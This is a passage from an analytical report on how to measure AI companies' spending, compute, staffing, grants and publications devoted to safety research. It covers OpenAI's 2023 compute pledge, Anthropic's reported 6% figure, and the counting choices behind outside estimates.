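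Share awards can have a similar effect. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that Anthropic's stock-based pay rose to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, from $286 million a year earlier. Under US rules, the cost of an employee's shares generally depends on their value when the company granted them. A company whose value has risen sharply may therefore report much higher pay for a safety researcher it hires this year than for a similar one hired earlier.

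The share of operating expenses spent on safety research can also change for reasons unrelated to research. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Anthropic's operating expenses that quarter were $17.5 billion, including $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. If the company had spent $500 million on safety research that quarter, the share would have been 2.9%, or 3.2% without the donation charges.

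Spending on computing has an even larger effect because it is growing so fast. *Leading AI companies*, from the research institute Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A safety team could receive many times its 2023 budget and still have a smaller share of the company's total spending.

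### What other companies have filed

Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and both disclosed what they spent on computing for R&D. The R&D figure is more useful than a single figure for all computing because it separates the cost of experiments and training from the cost of serving customers. If either company later disclosed how much computing its safety researchers used, readers could compare that with the R&D total.

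Comparing these filings with American ones requires care because the accounting rules differ. Companies listed in Hong Kong generally use international accounting standards or close equivalents. Under these, a company must treat development costs as an asset once a project passes certain tests, such as technical feasibility, and then spread the cost over several years. US companies record most such costs as expenses immediately. Two developers with identical research programmes could therefore report different R&D expenses for the same year.

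Disclosures can also differ in scope. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) note that Z.ai's figure covers the fees it paid to outside computing providers. Z.ai also owns some equipment but did not separately report what it spent using it for research. A safety team that worked mainly on the company's own machines would barely affect the published figure.

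SpaceX presents a different difficulty because it builds rockets and satellites and also owns the AI developer xAI, so a single R&D total would combine all three. A reader would first need a separate figure for the AI business to work out what share of it went on safety. SpaceX also sells computing, and according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors blog post about the computing Anthropic buys, its prospectus records a cloud contract worth $1.25 billion a month that runs to May 2029. Readers can thus learn from suppliers' filings what a developer pays when its own accounts don't show it. But a supplier doesn't know whether the customer used the rented chips to test a model for dangerous abilities or to train the next one.

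For AI laboratories inside larger groups, even the total amount of computing is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates Google DeepMind's computing at the end of 2025 as equivalent to between 1 million and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The range is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other AI products. For a given amount of computing used for safety research, the share of the total would be less than half as large at the top of that range as at the bottom.

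### Epoch AI's breakdowns

Epoch AI combined the Chinese filings with press reports about Anthropic to estimate what the three companies spend money on. The figures below are in millions of dollars, with each item's share of total spending in brackets.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Computing for R&D | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
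| Computing to serve customers | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | Included with staff | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |

Epoch AI took the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai from their prospectuses and classed any spending it could not assign as "other". For Anthropic, it relied on the news site The Information. Epoch AI added an expected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue of $4.5 billion to get total spending, and calculated the cost of serving customers from a reported profit margin of 40%. It counted the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training models as the company's spending on computing for R&D. Epoch AI calls the Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative".

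Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2025 looks reasonable in light of Anthropic's later filing. Sacra reports $4.38 billion of computing and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of the year, which would leave about $2.4 billion for the last quarter. That is between the roughly $2.0 billion spent in the previous quarter and the $3.4 billion spent in the next. This does not confirm how Epoch AI divided the total between research and customers, which matters more for judging research spending.

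Denain and Wu examined how much R&D computing went on final training runs, which produce the models that companies release, and how much went on the work that comes before them. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they started with the number of calculations needed to train each released model. They divided this by the number a chip can do in an hour, allowing for idle time, and multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price.

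Suppose a model took 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. A chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, working at 25% of that speed, does about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ calculations an hour. The training would take about 3.4 million chip-hours and cost $6.7 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu did not know the real efficiency or price, so they assumed that chips usually worked at 15% to 35% of peak speed in the main stage of training and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. Across those ranges, the example could cost from $3.6 million to $16.9 million. They repeated their calculation 50,000 times with different values to see how much the answers varied.

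Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's spending on R&D computing and 12.3% of Z.ai's. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 9.6% for OpenAI, or about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion the company spent on R&D computing in 2024. The MiniMax result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. The underlying data are also slightly inconsistent, since Denain and Wu put MiniMax's spending on R&D computing at $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, while Epoch AI's table lists $142 million for only the last nine of those months.

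The finding that most R&D computing goes on something other than final training is still fairly convincing, since it holds for all three companies with plenty of room for error. Denain and Wu say the remaining $4.5 billion at OpenAI went on experiments at different scales, artificial training data, basic research and other R&D work. Some of that may have been safety research, but the estimate doesn't show how much.

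The remainder also excludes some safety-related computing. Denain and Wu count the later stages of training as part of the final run, and those stages can include human feedback, which is dual-purpose research. A company that spent more on training its released models to refuse dangerous requests would appear to spend more on final training and less on everything else.

The estimate shows why a promise to devote a percentage of computing to safety, such as OpenAI's in 2023, needs to specify which computing is being counted. Ten percent of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 would have cost about $500 million, compared with about $50 million for 10% of the computing for its final training runs.

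### One budget, three safety shares

A company that wants to publish an honest figure for safety research has to decide how much of its shared computing costs to include, even if it has agreed on what counts as safety research and knows exactly who does it. Suppose it spends $1 billion a year on research, with $200 million going to researchers' pay and $800 million to a computing cluster they all share. A hundred of its 500 researchers work on safety, and their pay comes to $40 million. The figure for safety research is that $40 million plus whatever share of the $800 million the company assigns to them.

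A company that rents a computing cluster for both safety and other research could calculate the cost of the safety work in three ways. If it divided the rent by headcount and a fifth of its researchers worked on safety, it would assign a fifth of the rent to safety. If it divided the rent by use and safety jobs took 5% of the chip-hours, it would assign 5%. It could also count only what it would save on computing by stopping the safety work. That saving would be close to zero if the rent were fixed and the safety team ran its jobs when the chips would otherwise be idle.

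| Rule for sharing the cluster's cost | Safety's part of the cluster | Safety's total, with pay | Share of research budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| By headcount | $160 million | $200 million | 20% |
| By chip-hours used | $40 million | $80 million | 8% |
| By what the company would save | $0 | $40 million | 4% |

Dividing costs by headcount is simple, and companies often do it for costs such as rent. Chip-hours reflect what the researchers used, although an hour in the middle of the night counts the same as an hour when every team is waiting for a chip. The saving is the best measure of what the company gives up for safety, which is what outsiders usually want to know when they ask about commitment. It is also a realistic consideration because Anthropic's infrastructure contracts, according to Franzen, can require it to pay for capacity it does not use.

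Chip-hours are probably the best of the three rules for following one company over time, provided that the company keeps the same rule and publishes it. A company that switched from chip-hours to headcount could raise its safety share from 8% to 20% without doing any more safety research. Comparing two companies is harder, because each may have chosen the rule that suits it. If the company in the example also spends $3 billion on sales, administration and serving customers, its $80 million of safety spending under the chip-hours rule is 2% of its total spending.

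### Estimates from outside

Estimates of the percentage of AI companies' budgets spent on safety circulate in public debate, often without the calculations behind them. Calculating that percentage requires a definition of safety research, a figure for total spending, and a rule for dividing costs that safety research shares with other work. Published accounts can supply the total, but outsiders usually have to guess the rest.

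Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 show how much an estimate of safety spending depends on the assumptions behind it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a tenth of its roughly 5,300 employees work on safety and earn the average amount. Their pay would be $315 million, or 1.9% of the company's operating expenses. Adding a tenth of computing costs would raise the total to $1.21 billion, or 7.1%. As a share of all staff pay, their pay would be 10%. All three percentages rest on the same invented headcount, and a reader who saw only one of them could not tell how it was calculated.

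An outside estimate can still be worth making if the estimator explains each step and gives a range. Epoch AI does this in its estimates of computing. It names its sources, publishes its assumptions and says which figures are weak, so others can correct the estimates when a company releases better data. Readers cannot do this with a safety spending percentage published without sources or assumptions.

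### The case against publishing a figure

Companies have reasons other than secrecy for not publishing what they spend on safety research. One is that a published figure would encourage them to relabel other work as safety research. If customers, journalists or regulators rewarded a higher percentage, managers could move a reliability team into the safety department and report an increase without doing any more safety research. A company that kept to a careful, narrow definition would look worse than its competitors.

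Spending is also a poor measure of quality. One researcher with a good idea might reduce risk more than a large team repeating familiar tests. Some useful safety research is cheap, such as the training of InstructGPT. If a safety team halved the computing its experiments needed, its spending would fall, and the company might have to explain why it had cut its safety budget. A manager who wanted to avoid that could tell the team to use a bigger model than it needed.

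These are strong objections to setting a target for safety spending or ranking companies by it, but weaker objections to publishing the figure. Companies already report total R&D spending, and investors use it alongside other information even though it does not show whether the research was any good. Relabelling would be easier to spot if a company had to publish its definition of safety spending and its rule for sharing costs, and recalculate earlier years whenever it changed either. Outsiders would then have good reason to ask about a large fall in spending measured the same way, though the team might have become more efficient.

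## Compute pledges, staff numbers and outside grants

Companies also describe their safety research outside their financial accounts, by promising shares of their computing power, naming their research teams and announcing grants to outsiders. The best-known promise is OpenAI's from July 2023, to devote a fifth of its computing power to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The wording made it very hard for anyone, including the researchers meant to benefit, to tell whether OpenAI was keeping the promise.

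### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Existing methods such as human feedback depend on people judging a model's answers, and OpenAI expected them to fail once people could no longer follow what the model was doing. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then run it on a very large scale. This would take a lot of computing power, so a pledge of computing mattered more than a pledge of staff would have.

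OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. It said the team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current products, misuse, bias and discrimination. As first described, the pledge therefore did not cover fairness research or ordinary product safety.

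In May 2024, after both leaders had left, OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to 20%. About six people familiar with its work said it got much less, through the company's ordinary computing budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but managers routinely turned this team down. The team did publish an experiment in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

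Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike, however, said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, while another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

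So there is good evidence that the team did not get enough computing power. The evidence that OpenAI broke its promise is weaker, because other teams' work could also count towards it and the four-year period does not end until July 2027. But if the company's main research effort on the problem was getting far less than 20%, other teams would have had to use a lot of computing power on superintelligence to make up the difference.

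Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by describing a different approach to safety. They wanted to concentrate on testing models under development, with less theoretical work on making future models safe, and they wrote of a "harmony of safety and capabilities". There is a reasonable case for this approach, because researchers can test their ideas on real models, and a company that reviews its computing budget every quarter can move chips where they are most useful. But OpenAI had pledged the computing for a different purpose.

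In a July 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would keep its promise to give a fifth of its computing power to safety research and, if so, what steps it was taking. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could say yes without giving a figure.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Altman then posted that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted by NDTV.

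Altman presented this as the company's pledge from the previous July, but its purpose had become much broader. "Safety efforts" could include training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, which OpenAI had described in 2023 as separate work. He also left out the four-year period and the words "secured to date", so a reader could easily think OpenAI was promising a fifth of all the computing it would ever have.

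### The missing terms

To check the pledge, an outsider would need to know how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company did not give an amount in the announcement. "Secured" might mean only chips already running, or also chips that a supplier had agreed to provide later.

A fixed baseline also becomes less demanding as a company grows. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and set aside 20,000 of them for work on superintelligence. If it had a million equally powerful chips by 2027, it could keep the promise as written with the same 20,000, even though safety's share of its computing would have fallen from 20% to 2%.

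One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether the pledge meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year. The table applies these readings to the same invented stock of 100,000 chips. A chip-year is one chip running for one year.

| Reading of the pledge | Chip-years in the first year | Chip-years over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 20,000 | 80,000 |
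| 5% in every year | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 1% a year for three years, then 17% | 1,000 | 20,000 |

If the team received 1,000 chip-years in its first year, it got a twentieth of what OpenAI promised on the top row's reading of the pledge, and all of it on the bottom row's. On the bottom row's reading, nobody could show that OpenAI had broken the pledge until the pledge's final year, which began about two years after OpenAI disbanded the team.

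OpenAI also did not set a date for reporting its progress or name anyone to check it. It could have avoided most of the later argument by publishing the number of chip-hours it pledged, a minimum for each year, a list of the kinds of work that counted, and a date for reporting the total. None of this would have revealed what the researchers were working on.

The definition matters more now that safeguards use so much computing. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, August 2026) reports that figure for the company's new monitoring. The 2023 pledge was also for 20%, but it was for research on a problem nobody had solved, whereas monitoring is a safeguard that a company runs. Under Altman's 2024 wording, OpenAI could reasonably count monitoring as a safety effort, and might then reach 20% with hardly any research on superintelligence.

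### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic did not promise to keep the share at that level. But it disclosed the percentage, the total it was a share of, and the dates, all of which outsiders lacked when they tried to judge OpenAI's pledge.

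Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20% are not directly comparable because they are shares of different totals. Anthropic's total was the computing it used for research in one week, while OpenAI's was all the computing it had secured by a certain date, including whatever it used to serve customers. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 suggest that research took about 60% of Anthropic's computing. If that was still true in July 2026, safety work took about 3.6% of all of Anthropic's computing.

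A single week can also be unrepresentative. Suppose a safety team uses the same number of chips all year, and the company starts a training run that doubles its research computing. Safety's share falls from 6% to 3% until the run ends. Quarterly or annual averages would reduce these swings and make it harder for a company to choose a flattering week.

Anthropic published the figure a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how much of Anthropic's research is done by AI systems and how well people oversee AI agents. It calls computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Chips are expensive physical objects, and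 the software that assigns work to them keeps records, so an inspector has more to examine than with a manager's estimate of how staff spend their time.

Anthropic's 6% safety share is still self-reported. The company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor such figures, verify safety practices and report incidents. If they could publicly confirm the 6%, it would be much stronger evidence than OpenAI's assurance to the senators.

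### Sorting computing by purpose

Even an inspector with full access would need a rule for deciding what each computing job was for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job they run, with its chip-hours, chip type, user, model and data. The company would weight the hours, because newer chips do more work per hour. It would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and publish the totals. In one of their examples, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%.

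They argue that this basic method would be too unreliable if companies had a strong reason to cheat, but that further checks could limit the error to about 6%. That might be enough to confirm a drop from 66% to 20%. A safety share as small as the one Anthropic reported would be harder to confirm, since a few misclassified jobs could change it a lot.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition of capabilities work that reasonable experts would apply in the same way and that still works when companies redescribe their projects to avoid it. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one, partly so that companies subject to a limit could use their remaining computing for safety, but they would rather misclassify some harmless work as capabilities than miss real capabilities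 work.

The same caution would help with safety figures. If a company counted research as safety work only when that purpose was clear, it would publish a low percentage, but readers could trust that the true share was at least that high. Most work on human feedback would probably not count under this rule. Including every doubtful case would raise the percentage, but readers wouldn't know how much of it was dual-purpose research.

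Others want new pledges with clearer triggers. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that companies commit a quarter of their computing to safety once their models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The 25% figure is based on nuclear power, where safety accounts for roughly 20–30% of the capital cost of many plants, at the lower end. The comparison is loose, because a reactor's safety systems are mostly equipment with a known function, while safety research may fail. A shared score would make the pledge take effect at the same level of capability for every company, but the companies would still need to agree on what counts as safety.

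### Teams without numbers

Staff numbers are easier to understand than chip-hours, but companies have been no more willing to disclose them. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the name and mission of each team that worked mainly on technical safety research, and its approximate number of technical full-time equivalents (FTEs), a unit equal to one person working full time. It also asked them to distinguish immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting round a model's restrictions, from research on longer-term problems.

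Five of the nine companies in the index returned the survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. The staffing information they provided follows.

| Company | Teams or subjects named | Technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Systems and Alignment, with eight subteams and projects | None given |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | None given |
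| Meta | A preparedness, red teaming and alignment team, and an AI security team | None given |
| Z.ai | Safety Center | "10+" |
| Google DeepMind | No answer shown | No answer shown |

Z.ai's figure is a minimum, so the team could have 11 people or 200. The company also described the Safety Center's work as immediate product safety. The survey therefore produced no staffing figure for the longer-term research that the Institute had asked companies to report separately.

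OpenAI did name the heads of its two main groups and list research subjects, such as interpretability and preventing models from scheming, so outsiders can look for papers on them. But the list does not show how many people each subteam has or whether it gets the computing it needs. In early 2024 OpenAI could have answered the same question impressively by naming the Superalignment team, which was short of chips and would last only a few more months.

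OpenAI wrote several paragraphs elsewhere in the survey about emergency response and its work on mental health, so lack of effort does not explain the missing staff numbers. Companies have better reasons for leaving them out. Like a breakdown of spending, staff numbers could reveal a laboratory's priorities to rivals, and recruiters could use them to find small teams worth poaching. Numbers for individual teams also go out of date whenever a company reorganises. A single rounded total for all technical safety research would largely avoid these problems.

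The Institute's instructions would have caused some difficulty even if every company had answered. The Institute asked for FTEs but told companies to count each person once, according to their main team. Suppose ten people on a safety team spend 60% of their time on safety research, and 30 engineers on other teams spend 20% of theirs. Each group contributes six FTEs, for a total of 12, but under these instructions the company would report only the ten people on the safety team.

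A company that spreads safety work across the organisation, as Altman and Brockman seemed to favour, may do more of it than the size of its safety team suggests. But an engineer who is supposed to spend a fifth of the week on safety may drop that work when a product is late. Outsiders can follow a dedicated team from year to year if the company doesn't keep renaming it.

The Future of Life Institute's examples of technical safety research included interpretability and tests of dangerous capabilities, but not fairness. A company with a large team studying bias might not have mentioned that team, so the companies' answers are not evidence of how many people work on fairness.

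### Counting staff from outside

Companies do not publish how many of their staff work on safety, so outsiders have tried to estimate the number. Olson (2026) wrote in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, but called the calculation "a rough estimate". Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives a figure of about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

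Mentat points out that the counting method is undisclosed and that nobody has defined a safety role. Alignment researchers, policy staff and people who deal with abusive users do very different jobs. An average also hides differences between companies. Mentat cites reports that put xAI's safety team at two or three people and OpenAI's at about 200.

Safety's share of staff also depends on which employees are counted. The total of 11,000 presumably includes lawyers, salespeople and office staff. If half the employees were technical and all 373 safety staff were among them, safety's share of technical staff would be 6.8%. Both measures are valid, but the share of technical staff is closer to what people want to know when they ask how a laboratory divides its researchers between safety and capability.

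Outside estimates of staff numbers often rely on job titles, for example from professional networking sites. AI laboratories commonly give researchers a general title such as "member of technical staff", which does not show what they study. A search for "safety" in job titles would therefore miss many safety researchers, and it would include some people who moderate content or write policy. Profiles may also be out of date, and some researchers have none.

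These errors do not necessarily cancel out. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, of whom 100 do safety research. A search finds 60 of the 100 and wrongly includes 2% of the other 4,900, which adds 98 people. The estimate is 158, even though the search missed 40% of the safety researchers. Because safety researchers are a small share of staff, even a low error rate among other employees can greatly inflate the estimate.

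Someone estimating staff numbers could instead use a company's papers and research plans to count the people who seem to be working on each subject. This avoids relying on vague job titles, but it misses people who publish nothing and those who work on safety only part of the time. A careful estimate would use both methods and give a range for each company. It would also list the kinds of job included, so that a company could correct mistakes without publishing its staff list.

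Staff numbers may become less useful, however they are counted, because AI systems now do part of the research. Wheatley explains that people increasingly give work to AI agents, which can pass dozens of tasks to other agents. A safety team of 20 with plenty of computing power might therefore run more experiments than a team of 50 without it. Readers would learn more from staff and computing figures together than from either alone.

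### Grants, credits and access

Companies also fund safety research by people they do not employ. This funding is easier to check than internal spending because recipients can confirm they received it and outsiders can often read the results.

OpenAI has announced several grant programmes for outside research. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had set aside $2 million for independent research on AI and mental health and had received more than 1,000 applications. That is less than $2,000 per application, so most applicants presumably received nothing. OpenAI also runs a grant programme for cybersecurity research.

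In November 2026 OpenAI committed another $2 million to an international network of scientists studying how AI affects children. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*, the researchers keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive findings. Those terms make the grant more valuable as evidence, because a company that sells chatbots to families is paying for research that may embarrass it. Neither $2 million commitment is for controlling superintelligent systems, so a definition of safety research based on extreme risk would exclude both.

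Some support comes as credits, which let researchers use a company's models without paying. OpenAI told the Institute that it gives credits to all outside testers who need them, and that it does not consider the credits a financial incentive because testers mainly use them for the evaluations. Adding credits to cash at their normal price can overstate what a company spends. If a company makes a 40% margin on its models, $1 million of credits at the normal price costs it about $600,000 to provide. Recipients also can't use credits to pay a research assistant.

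For some research, access to a model matters more than money. The Institute asked companies about the deepest access they had given any outside tester before a recent release, with options ranging from the ordinary product to direct access to the model's internal workings. OpenAI had provided a version that was not trained to refuse harmful requests, and Google DeepMind a version with its safety filters switched off. Both help testers find out what a model can do if someone misuses it. But researchers who want to know why a model behaves as it does usually need access to its internal workings, which neither company reported giving.

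Both companies also limited how many queries testers could make, although the limits were higher than usual. Google DeepMind said it did not record testers' prompts or the model's answers, which helps researchers who want to keep their methods private from the company. OpenAI said it could offer not to retain the data if asked, where technically feasible.

This kind of testing partly serves the company, which gets help with a product it is about to release. Google DeepMind pays its testers and says that the payments do not depend on what they find. OpenAI requires testers to get approval before publishing results from pre-release testing. METR published its work after OpenAI reviewed it, and said the review had not changed its conclusions. Still, an independent grant with full freedom to publish is better evidence of support for outside research than access to a model on the company's terms.

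The largest sums linked to OpenAI come from the separate, nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which has initially committed $25 billion to curing disease and making society resilient to AI. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within 12 months. The resilience work includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research, but OpenAI did not say in its survey answer how much each would get. The $1 billion is therefore not a measure of OpenAI's spending on safety research, because the money is the Foundation's and some of it may go to medicine.

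### How large is a $2 million grant?

A grant that would transform a university laboratory can be a very small expense for an AI company. The $2 million for research on children is 0.04% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D computing in 2024, or about three and a half hours of that spending.

People often compare grants with revenue. If a company earns $10 billion in a year and gives $2 million to outside researchers, the grants are 0.02% of its revenue. This percentage is a fair measure of how much of its revenue the company shares with outside researchers. It does not measure the company's whole safety effort, because it leaves out the salaries and computing of its own safety teams.

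Suppose the same company also spends $300 million a year on safety research by its own staff. Its grants are still 0.02% of revenue. A competitor with equal revenue and no safety researchers could give away $20 million and appear ten times as generous, while spending less than a tenth as much on safety research overall. The competitor's grants might still add more to public knowledge if the first company left most of its findings unpublished.

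## Counting safety and fairness publications

Outsiders can count a company's publications without its help, and several people have done so for safety research at the leading AI companies. But two of these counts could give quite different impressions of the same company, mostly because the people counting made different decisions about where to look, what to include and how to divide the credit.

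### Four counts

The Future of Life Institute published the most recent count in July 2026. It covers technical research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or working out how they reach their answers. It excludes research on making models more capable, papers on hallucination (when a model makes things up) and the model cards that describe new products. The 2026 figures run to 31 May.

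| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A company with a count of zero may still do safety research. The Institute found no publications from Z.ai but credits the company with "some proactive safety research built into products".

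Zach Stein-Perlman, whose website AI Lab Watch tracks companies' safety practices, compiled the list behind these figures up to July 2025. The Institute's staff then added later publications and five more companies. In the post accompanying an early version, *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, Stein-Perlman called the spreadsheet "currently unreliable" and acknowledged that the rules for inclusion were inconsistent and that the list mostly ignored collaborations with outside researchers. The list may have improved since then, but because the compilers changed in mid-2025, some of the change in that year's figures could reflect different judgements about what belongs on the list.

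Delaney and colleagues' count is now mainly of historical interest. The 80 papers they counted date from January 2022 to July 2024 and fall into nine approaches. Human feedback had the most papers (31), followed by interpretability (19), robustness to unusual inputs (10) and safety evaluations (9). The remaining 11 papers were spread across the other five approaches.

In their 2024 count, Delaney and colleagues found no papers on "control", which means limiting the damage that a misaligned model could do. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both providing mentors for outside researchers working on control, according to the Future of Life Institute. The 2024 count is therefore out of date as a guide for funders looking for neglected subjects.

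In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. They defined safety research broadly as any work that makes AI systems safer or more reliable, before or after release, including work on privacy, security, policy and bias. They found 383 safety papers from the companies and 795 from the universities.

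*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) measured safety's share of each company's research output rather than the total number of safety publications. It covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's going back to 2021, and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. A Google language model estimated from each title how likely the work was to concern safety, capabilities or something else. The results suggested that safety's share had fallen steadily at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at DeepMind.

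### How the choices change the number

A count of a company's safety papers depends on where researchers look and which groups they treat as part of the company. OpenAlex, a free database of research, contains no papers from Anthropic, so a researcher who used only OpenAlex would count none for the company. Strauss and colleagues used OpenAlex but added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They did not do this for Meta, and they acknowledge that they probably underestimate corporate research as a result. Delaney and colleagues did not include papers from Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, until it merged with DeepMind in April 2023.

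Joint work also complicates the count, because many papers have authors from several organisations. The table shows how much credit one company would get for three invented papers under three common counting rules.

| Paper | Credit to the first author's employer | Full credit for any author | Credit divided among authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five authors, all at the company | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four authors, two at the company, including the first | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
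| Ten authors, two at the company, with a university researcher first | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 1.7 |

Delaney and colleagues credited each paper to the first author's employer, and also counted any relevant paper that a company had published on its own website. Strauss and colleagues counted every paper with at least one author from an organisation on their list, then divided the credit. Dividing the credit reduced the companies' total from 383 safety papers to 255, and the universities' from 795 to 438. The number of university papers per company paper fell from 2.1 to 1.7, which made the companies look relatively more productive.

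Duplicates can inflate a total because the same project may appear as a preprint (a version posted before peer review), a conference paper and a blog post. Strauss and colleagues removed repeated titles and generally kept the peer-reviewed version, but this does not work if the title has changed. Their dataset lists OpenAI's work on InstructGPT under the title of an earlier version, "Aligning language models to follow instructions". Ouyang and colleagues' paper on the same work has a different title, so title matching would count the two separately.

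Researchers then have to decide which papers are about safety. Delaney and colleagues read the titles and abstracts themselves and used a language model to check their categories. Strauss and colleagues had thousands of papers to sort, so they relied more on software. They searched for words such as "safety", "bias", "control" and "testing", then used a language model to judge whether each match was safety research. This step removed about two-thirds of the matches, so keywords alone would have roughly tripled the total.

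A classifier may apply a broad definition narrowly. Strauss and colleagues' definition covers reliability, which seems to include most research on hallucination, but only 55% of the papers that mentioned hallucination, coding errors or factual errors were classified as safety papers.

The January 2026 analysis used only titles, which are sometimes uninformative. For example, "Putting up Bumpers", a 2025 piece by the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, proposes catching misalignment with overlapping tests and safeguards, but its title doesn't mention AI or safety. The author also rounded the language model's probabilities to 0% or 100%. If the model gives each of ten posts a 40% chance of being about safety, the best estimate is about four safety posts, but rounding gives zero. At 60% each, the best estimate is six, but rounding gives ten.

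A simple total also does not account for company size. In the post about his early list, Stein-Perlman argued that a smaller company deserves more credit for the same amount of safety research, but he found company size too hard to measure. Dividing the number of papers by the number of researchers would help, but companies mostly do not publish how many researchers they have.

### Choosing a denominator

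The share of papers that are about safety depends on the total used, and it is easy to pick the wrong one. In an appendix, Strauss and colleagues list 255 safety papers from companies beside 1,272 for "All Generative AI", which suggests a share of 20.0%. For universities, the figures are 438 and 3,140, or 13.9%. But the totals in the main part of the study are 1,527 for companies and 3,578 for universities. Each is exactly the sum of the two appendix figures, so the appendix figures for "All Generative AI" seem to exclude safety papers.

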